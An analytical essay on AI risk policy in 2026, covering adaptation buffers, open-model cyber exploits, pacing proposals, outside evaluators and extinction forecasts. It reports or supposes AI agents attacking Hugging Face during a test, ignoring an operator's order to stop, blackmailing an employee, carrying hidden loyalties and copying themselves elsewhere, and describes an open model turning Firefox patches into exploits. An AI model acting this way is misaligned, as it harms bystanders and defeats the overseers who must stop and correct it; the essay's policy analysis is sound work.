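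Toner suggests two ways to lengthen buffers. Companies can delay the spread of new models by keeping them private for some months, and better forecasts and uplift trials can reveal a danger earlier. Governments then have to use this time, for instance by helping power companies improve their security or by stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly argued that society needs to become better able to cope with AI, alongside efforts to change what AI can do.

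Toner's biological example shows how hard it is to tell when a buffer begins. In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already started, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. Open-weight models trail the leading models by months, so the buffer could be over by now. But the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found little measurable benefit for novices, which suggests that the danger was further off than OpenAI's tests implied. The buffer may therefore have started later than Toner thought, and nobody knows how much of it is left.

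Fast progress also makes buffers overlap. If a country needs a year to prepare for each new dangerous capability and one appears every year, it prepares for one at a time. If one appears every six months, it is always preparing for two, even though each buffer is as long as before. Toner is pessimistic about a world that faces several new forms of misuse within a few years, along with economic disruption and a possible loss of control. She argues that using buffers well is better than trying to restrict models forever, but she doesn't claim that it will be enough.

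### Attack and defence

Whether a buffer is long enough depends on how long defenders take:

**exposure = time to repair everywhere − warning time**

In an invented example, a browser maker needs four months to find and fix its flaws and update its users, while a hospital needs 12 months to secure its old equipment. If both get eight months' warning of the same AI model, the browser maker finishes four months early and the hospital is exposed for four months. If they get only five months' warning, the browser maker still finishes a month early, but the hospital is exposed for seven months.

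Defenders have advantages in software. They can use the strongest models first and see all their own code, and a single repair protects every customer who installs it. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber to approved customers on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within limits that researchers set. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model built working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. It also found 81 serious new flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, which Mozilla began repairing soon after.

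If open models stay four to seven months behind, a comparable model will become available to everyone between March and June 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. Organisations outside the approved group have until then to install the fixes that the group produces.

The repairs themselves can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before the finished update reaches users. Epoch AI gave the published changes to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could then steal files from a user who visited a malicious website. The delay between closed and open models gives no protection here, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Software makers would have to ship repairs almost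 as soon as they publish them.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) offers a test of how bad the overall balance is. Lambert argued in the autumn that GLM 5.3 had reached roughly the level that made Mythos Preview alarming in April, yet little had changed in the month after GLM 5.3's release. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", then strained the teams who respond to break-ins. Lambert still expects turbulence rather than catastrophe, but admits he is nervous. He notes that an attacker with the Firefox exploit would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it.

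His reading fits the evidence so far, since the harm has mostly fallen on people who run large digital services. But that evidence covers only a few months, and criminals need time to build a new tool into their operations. The surge in reported flaws could mean that defenders are finding them first, or that far more remain to be found.

Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Both points seem right, because few hospitals have engineers who could put a new model to work during an emergency, as Hugging Face does.

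The balance is worse in biology because a vaccine takes time to test and manufacture, even if AI designs it in an afternoon. The most useful defences are therefore ones that governments can put in place before they know which disease is coming, such as screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing drugs that work against many viruses.

### What a lead means for power

For someone trying to seize power, what matters most is the size of their lead over everyone else. At the current pace, an eight-month lead gives the same advantage in time horizon as a lead of almost 16 months did when horizons doubled every seven months. A chief executive or a government therefore needs less of a head start than before.

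Public release dates understate the gap between insiders and outsiders, because companies use models internally before they release them. If the leader in the example also uses each model internally for two months before release, the effective delay is ten months, and the horizon of its best model is 6.9 times as long as that of the best model its rival can use.

The leading companies are closer together than that. At exploiting software flaws, Mythos Preview was only about four months ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At the current pace, a four-month gap means a ratio of about 2.2. A company with so small a lead seems unlikely to be able to overpower a state, especially when a rival could sell the state a model almost as good. The danger grows if one company's research begins to accelerate itself, because its lead would then widen every month.

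### Time to study one model before the next

Loss of control may come with no adaptation buffer. Criminals have to wait for a capability to reach them, but a dangerously misaligned model could do harm as soon as its own developers run it. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could misuse them. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument because, she writes, people have long experience of adapting to tools that help criminals but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

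The relevant measure is the time between models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, about as long. An outside team that began such a study on the day a model came out would finish around the time the next one was released. At that pace, a year-long study would finish after four newer models had come out.

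Observers in a hurry also find it hard to judge what a new model means. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though the comparison is loose because METR had moved to harder tasks by then. Still, the later results suggest that an expert with excellent information may have been closer before she changed her mind in response to a single release.

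AI can speed up some safety research. If models help safety researchers as much as they help everyone else, the researchers may run as many experiments per model as before. More computing power can also speed up the search for deception in an agent's records. But some evidence takes a fixed amount of time to collect, such as how a model behaves over six months of ordinary use. Developers have to wait for that evidence if they want it before building a successor.

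### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor think this picture gives too much weight to what models can do. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world through people and institutions. They call AI "normal" to describe the technology today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

They separate three stages. Invention produces a new method or model, innovation turns it into a useful product, and diffusion spreads it through society. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. One company trains a better language model, another uses it to build a research tool for lawyers, and then somebody has to persuade law firms to use the tool. Each stage has its own pace, and faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up diffusion.

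Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations and regulators to limit the speed of AI adoption in safety-critical fields, because mistakes there can kill people. They also argue that test scores are a poor guide to economic usefulness. If they are right, society will have years to notice problems and respond, and drastic measures will do more harm than good. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* accepts that people will misuse AI but points to how hard it was to control nuclear weapons, which took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Even that worked only partly, and only because bombs need enriched uranium. Toner makes much the same point about uranium, so she and the defenders of "normal technology" disagree less about how to handle misuse than about how much time there is to do it.

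A good deal of evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Naam's figures show a large gap between test results and real work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Lawmaking has also moved at its usual pace, and the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models reportedly still leaves out open-weight ones. Even when a model scores well in tests, hospitals have to buy equipment, train staff and satisfy regulators before they can rely on it.

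The argument about slow adoption is much weaker for software attacks. A criminal who wants to use a new model doesn't need a regulator's approval or a training programme, and loses little if the model makes mistakes. One criminal attacked about thirty AI companies to reach a Claude model before its release.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly fits badly inside AI laboratories, where the people who invent a model are its first users. They need no persuading, and they can use it to work on its successor as soon as training ends. METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this only speeds up invention, not diffusion. That is a good reply about jobs or medicine, but not about loss of control, which could begin in one company's data centre, or a coup, which needs only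 one leader and one army to adopt AI.

Armies fall somewhere in between. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 and by 2026 was using the resulting software to support nearly all its strikes in Iran. Nine years is quick for a safety-critical field but slow compared with the 15 months it took Claude to write most of Anthropic's code.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want readers to judge their thesis by any one product. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticises people who accepted the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. An impressive model in 2026 likewise isn't strong evidence against it. A better test is whether organisations outside the technology industry start to rely on AI for serious decisions within months of being able to, and there is little sign of that yet.

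Slow adoption protects an organisation only from its own AI's mistakes, not from attackers who adopted AI sooner. A hospital that is slow to buy new software is usually also slow to fix its old software. In early December, the news site The Record reported that a suspected ransomware attack had forced a Paris clinic to cancel nearly 150 operations. Whether or not the attackers used AI, caution about using it in medicine would not have kept them out.

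## Where the dangers feed each other, and what countermeasures do

Misuse and loss of control can each lead to the other, so a measure against one often affects both. The measure may also make it easier or harder for a few people to take power.

### How one danger leads to another

Pachocki thinks an AI agent trained and told to commit malicious acts is likely to go further than its operator intended, because it may generalise from those acts to more extreme ones. A criminal who retrains an open-weight model to stop refusing requests might also weaken whatever made the model keep to its instructions. This is still a prediction, and Pachocki gives no example of it.

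Pachocki also expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to get people's help through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. An employee who gave such an agent a password might look like the culprit, even though the agent made the plan.

A hidden loyalty could make misuse look like misalignment. If an executive secretly trained a military system to obey the company, and the system one day ignored its commander, the army would probably suspect misalignment. It might then send the system for repair to the company that had sabotaged it.

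Fear of misuse can also make loss of control more likely by speeding up the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Pachocki says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other people's AI. Each developer that hurries for these reasons gives its rivals a reason to hurry too, and all of them have less time to study what they build.

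### A rule for borderline cases

Two questions settle most borderline cases. Did a person want this harm, and could that person have called it off?

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to extort $10 million from a manufacturer. The agent then attacks 40 hospitals, ignores the criminal's order to stop, and does another $400 million of damage. The first $10 million counts as misuse and the other $400 million as loss of control. If the criminal had instead been able to stop the agent but let it continue to collect the ransoms, all $410 million would count as misuse.

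| Case | Did a person want the harm? | Could they call it off? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent steals data as instructed | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| An agent attacks hospitals nobody told it to attack | No | No | Loss of control |
| Weapons secretly obey an executive | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| Later versions of those weapons ignore the executive too | No | No | Loss of control |
| An agent blackmails an employee into helping it | No | No | Loss of control |

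Harm that nobody wanted but that people could stop is a warning of loss of control rather than a full case of it. The attack on Hugging Face is an example, because people could stop it once OpenAI noticed.

The rule assigns the damage, but it doesn't make the causes independent. Without the criminal's order, the agent would not have attacked any hospitals. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe that requires misuse is 3%, the chance of one that requires loss of control is 2%, and both figures include a 1% chance of a catastrophe that requires both. The total risk is 3% + 2% − 1% = 4%. Preventing all misuse would reduce it by three percentage points, and preventing all loss of control would reduce it by two. The dangers can therefore be counted separately, but adding the counts together would include the overlap twice.

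### Restricting models, releasing them, or building them in one place

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for a powerful AI system aligned to a malicious person. Better alignment makes this problem worse, because the system serves its owner more reliably. The paper recommends keeping malicious people away from large computing clusters and limiting the open release of the most powerful models.

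Restricting access to strong models reduces misuse as long as criminals can't get an equally good model elsewhere. It does little about loss of control, since a developer's own agents keep running inside the company. It also gives insiders exclusive use of the models for longer. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If Anthropic keeps using those models itself, the pause will protect the public from criminals but widen the gap between the models Anthropic can use and those available to everyone else.

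Guarding a model's trained parameters against theft has fewer drawbacks. It keeps out criminals and hostile states without stopping ordinary customers from using the model, and a misaligned model that tried to copy itself elsewhere would face some of the same barriers. Parekh reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but that number doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

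Releasing open weights spreads power more widely, since no company or government can cut off the people who use the model. But it also removes most barriers to misuse. Its effect on loss of control is mixed. Outside researchers can examine an open model without its developer's permission, but nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerously misaligned. Open models also make it harder to slow AI research, because anyone with enough chips can use them for that research. Anthropic has asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but says it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison.

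A developer could compromise by releasing the weights after a delay, which gives defenders time to prepare. As with other adaptation buffers, this helps more against hacking than against biological attacks, where defences take longer to build.

Putting all advanced development into one national project could reduce both misuse and loss of control. Guards would have one set of parameters to protect, and no domestic rival would push the project to cut corners, though foreign rivals still would. But a single theft or bad training decision would affect all the country's best systems. A national project would also be the worst of these options for power concentration, because whoever controlled it would have no domestic competitor.

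Governments can centralise the power to stop AI development without centralising development itself. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, asked the American government to require an off-switch in all advanced AI systems and to use antitrust law to prevent a few companies from dominating the field. An agency that can only forbid things is less useful to a would-be dictator than a project that owns the models. The agency could still serve a leader by blocking opponents' systems and approving those of friends, so its decisions would need to be open to appeal.

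### Outside evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

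Outside evaluation helps most with loss of control, because dangerous behaviour can appear before a company releases a model. It also makes power concentration harder, because an executive who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty in a model would have to get it past people whose jobs don't depend on the company. Evaluators can do less about misuse, which mostly happens after release, but they can test the safeguards against it.

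Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks have supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, he writes, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. If they earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to that between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

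METR's record supports both sides. It has published sharp criticism of Anthropic's safety case, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic withheld much of METR's best evidence on the pace of research and dropped a planned check, and METR could not prevent either. Karpf's objection is therefore strongest against voluntary evaluation. A government could answer much of it by giving evaluators legal powers, paying them from a levy on AI companies, and making them wait before taking a job at a company they had inspected.

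### The pacing proposals of 2026

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. It became a mainstream proposal on 28 July, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It had 1,224 signatures by the next day. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later but did not ask for a slowdown yet.

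Amodei and Pachocki both signed the letter. An early count found 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 4% of their combined staff by its own staff figures. Anthropic had the highest share, at 9.8%. Little can be inferred about the other 96%, since many may not have seen the letter in time, but the signatories included an unusually large number of senior researchers.

They wanted different things. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball of OpenAI had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". Ball's colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter was too mild. He argued that human security measures would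 be useless once recursive self-improvement began in earnest.

Amodei's September essay went further and called for a slowdown now. He proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside companies, setting common safety standards and limits on pace for companies in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk.

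On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
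2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no new legal requirements, though the measures could later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers limits the pace of development or lets an outsider block a model. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

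The accord still has some value. A board committee that has received a written warning can't easily claim later that it didn't know. But a company that breaks its promises risks only embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit.

In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe its five parts:

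- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test every frontier model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
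- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The last part resembles a proposal in *Coordinated Pausing*, written when GPT-4 was new, that all frontier developers stop certain research if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Amodei's version would rely on law rather than on the developers' cooperation.

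Congress could take up these ideas when Democrats gain control of both chambers in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes.

### How much a waiting period slows things down

Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

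A wait delays the next model by less than its full length, because researchers can go on using the old model in the meantime. If the new model would make the work go s times as fast as the old one does, each day of waiting still achieves 1/s of a day's progress. The delay is therefore:

**delay = wait × (1 − 1/s)**

| Speed with the new model (s) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
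| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule burdens companies little while AI adds little to research, and burdens them more as recursive self-improvement gets stronger, which is when a delay is most useful. The longer waits also give outsiders time to assess the companies' work. A study as long as METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic would fit into 90 days, but not into 60 or 14.

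The rule has two obvious loopholes. A company could release a series of small upgrades, none of which counts as "significantly" more capable. The safety work it exempts could also speed up progress on capabilities. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole, and gives the example of training models on human feedback, a safety technique that was key to building the first AI assistants.

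Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its security and alignment. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a rival that doesn't slow down can lengthen its models' time horizons by about 30% during a six-week delay. That makes the delay a real sacrifice, since Parekh reports Amodei saying that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

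### Who gains from a slower pace?

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

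Some parts of the plan fit the charge better than others. Testing and paperwork cost a rich company proportionally less than a new competitor, and Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require. But small companies far from the frontier would be exempt, and a limit on using the strongest models for research would restrict the leaders first. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted friendly rules probably wouldn't ask for either.

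Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks the head of a leading AI company shouldn't set the pace for the whole industry. He wrote in September that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. That criticism fits the November essay less well, since Amodei wrote there that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf's question about who should decide still matters, because somebody has to define the thresholds and the industry has most of the expertise. An executive could sincerely prefer rules that happen to suit the company.

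The companies may also break the law if they set the pace together. In early September, state lawmakers called on all frontier developers to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Within hours of the publication of Amodei's essay on 12 September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI expressed support, according to Parekh. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the plaintiffs see the leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful agreement among competitors.

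American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. But several executives publicly praising the same idea doesn't prove an agreement, and companies may usually lobby together for regulation. The suit therefore looks weak if the plaintiffs have only public statements. It could still discourage the detailed private talks that effective pacing would need. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

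A law that sets the pace would avoid most of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals. A company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic has done, but then it alone is at a disadvantage.

### Rivals abroad, and the need for defence

Authoritarian states could take the lead if only democracies slow down. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If China kept its current pace, the extra year he hopes to gain would erase a 12-month lead, and two years would put China well ahead.

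Amodei wants to slow China down as well. He proposes tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, a ban on Chinese use of data centres abroad, better protection for trained parameters, and a crackdown on distillation. Slower American progress would also slow any rival that relies on copying American models. These measures might preserve much of the American lead, but nobody knows how much, and they would probably make China less willing to cooperate on safety.

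The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies alone can't govern risks on this scale. It proposes a United Nations process for verifying what AI developers do, drawing on decades of arms control. A UN process would give China more reason to take part, but such negotiations tend to be slow. The White House has taken a smaller step by agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, even if the two governments agree on nothing else.

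Pachocki argues that people need stronger AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. If a safety-minded company slows down alone, its customers may have to defend themselves against attackers with better models. But he warns against using this need as an excuse for recklessness.

The need for defence is a better argument against slowing down alone than against everyone slowing down together. Attackers mostly use models that frontier companies built or that others copied from them, so if all those companies slow down, attackers eventually do too. A hospital might still need 12 months to secure its equipment, but fewer new kinds of attack would appear in that time. Pacing could also allow time to improve security around biology laboratories, as Noahpinion suggests. Exempting defensive work from a waiting period would preserve some of the benefit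 of stronger models, provided that companies don't relabel ordinary research as defence.

### Measures that work whichever danger is nearer

| Measure | Misuse | Power concentration | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest models from the public | Helps for some months | Makes it worse | Little effect |
| Release open weights | Makes it worse | Helps | Mixed |
| Build AI in one national project | Probably helps | Makes it much worse | Helps if the project slows down |
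| Protect parameters from theft | Helps | Little effect | Helps |
| Give outside evaluators legal powers | Helps a little | Helps | Helps |
| One company slows down alone | May weaken defence | Helps if it is the leader | Helps inside that company |
| All frontier companies slow down | Helps | Depends on who sets the pace | Helps most |

Governments don't need to know which danger is nearer before they require better protection of model parameters or give evaluators legal powers, because neither measure makes any of the dangers much worse. The same is nearly true of a general slowdown if it covers every frontier company, exempts real defensive work, and lets courts and legislators overrule the body that sets its pace.

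The other measures require choosing which danger to put first. Someone who mainly fears bioterrorism has good reason to keep strong models private, while someone who mainly fears a coup has good reason to spread them widely. A single national project makes sense only if loss of control or misuse seems much more pressing than power concentration, and people trust whoever will run it, including future leaders.

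A developer can publish a model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out, which favours waiting while the dangers are unclear. Waiting also carries an irreversible risk, because a group with exclusive access might use the delay to take power. That risk is probably small for now because the leading companies are only a few months apart, but the case for waiting would weaken quickly if one pulled far ahead.

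## Forecasts, and how to work out which danger comes first

Keeping a strong model private, or sharing it widely, makes sense only if you already have a view about which danger is nearer. During 2026, several people in and around the AI industry stated their views publicly. A few gave numbers, but these are hard to compare because they cover different events and periods.

### Who puts which danger first

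The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) puts human misuse first in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If it did turn on people, they would have many ways to fight back, including other, equally powerful AI systems. He thinks it much more likely that people will train AI for destructive missions against one another.

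The argument from intelligence is weaker than the argument about rival AI systems. Plenty of clever people have been cruel, and nothing known about how companies train AI guarantees that a more capable system will care more about people. A system could also do enormous damage while pursuing some other goal, without wanting to exterminate anyone. The argument about rival systems is stronger because attackers rarely act unopposed. But it depends on the defending systems being well aligned, and systems trained in similar ways might share the same flaws.

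The philosopher Michael Huemer also puts human misuse first, in "I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords", an article in the journal *AI & Society*.

Other sceptics focus less on misuse than on why extinction is unlikely. Sauvik Das, interviewed by ABC News, thinks existential risk is overhyped. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, sees AI's problems multiplying, but none involving "a digital demon that kills us all". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligent AI will arrive, then points to several checkpoints on any path from there to extinction.

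If the checkpoints are independent, an AI system with a 50% chance of getting past each of five would get past all of them about 3% of the time. But a system capable enough to pass one is more likely to pass the next, so the true figure would be higher.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, is far more worried. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him on the chance that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views.

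Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, but he fears that AI will soon improve itself to the point where it threatens humanity. He sees no clear way to align superintelligent systems. GDN Online notes that he did not explain how such systems would kill everyone.

Hubinger's estimate therefore rests on several steps. To use invented figures, someone could reach it by giving AI a 60% chance of improving itself to superhuman level within ten years, a 50% chance of still being unaligned by then, and a 35% chance of killing everyone if both happen. Multiplying these gives 10.5%. Hubinger's job gives him unusually good evidence about the first two steps but much less about the third, and someone who put the third at 3.5% would get about 1%.

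Amodei warned about agents taking over the internet, which is a much smaller disaster than the one Hubinger has in mind, and Amodei gave no probability for it. He also lists misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's serious risks. But the two developments that convinced him to call for a slowdown both concern loss of control. They are AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face.

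Critics doubted his motives. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. It is harder to see a commercial motive for Coxon, who gave up his job. But people who take jobs in AI safety were probably more worried than most to begin with, so their alarm is weaker evidence than alarm from someone who started out unconcerned.

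| Who | Event | By when | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Amodei | Agents become able to take over the internet | 6 to 12 months from September 2026 | None |
| Franzen | People use AI to hurt and kill one another | No date | "Much higher" than for extinction by AI |
| Das | Existential catastrophe | No date | Lower than media coverage suggests |

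These positions conflict less than they seem. Nobody in the table gives a number for a catastrophe caused by misuse, so a person could accept Hubinger's 10% and still expect misuse to kill thousands of people first.

### What earlier surveys found

Few surveys have asked about both dangers. One that did was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to say how it had probably happened.

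Three of the five named scenarios involved AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%. The other two, intentional misuse and a war made worse by AI, each had a median between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios", many of which nobody had yet described in public, was 20%.

Respondents disagreed much more than the medians suggest. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Their median confidence in their answers was two on a scale from zero to six, where zero meant choosing at random. The survey covered how an existential catastrophe would happen if one did, but not when. A danger could account for most of the risk of existential catastrophe and still arrive later than a misuse disaster from which people recover.

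Machine-learning researchers more generally have also given substantial odds of extinction. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that people had failed to control the AI.

The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. In the same survey, 73% of respondents said that dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. Researchers evidently took both dangers seriously, but they weren't asked which would come first.

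Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider the risk a real concern. Both points are reasonable, since the survey is good evidence that the worry is common in the field but poor evidence of how large the risk is.

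People with a record of accurate forecasting tend to give much lower odds of human extinction from AI than AI specialists do. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting world events. The median expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from both sides of the argument to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 points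 by only one point. If that is typical, a few more years of evidence may not produce agreement either.

### What experts and the public expect now

In late 2025, a group of 272 AI experts from many countries rated 24 risks over three rounds. Between rounds, they saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons. They estimated the chance that, by 2030, each risk would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations did nothing new to prevent it.

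| Risk | No new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |

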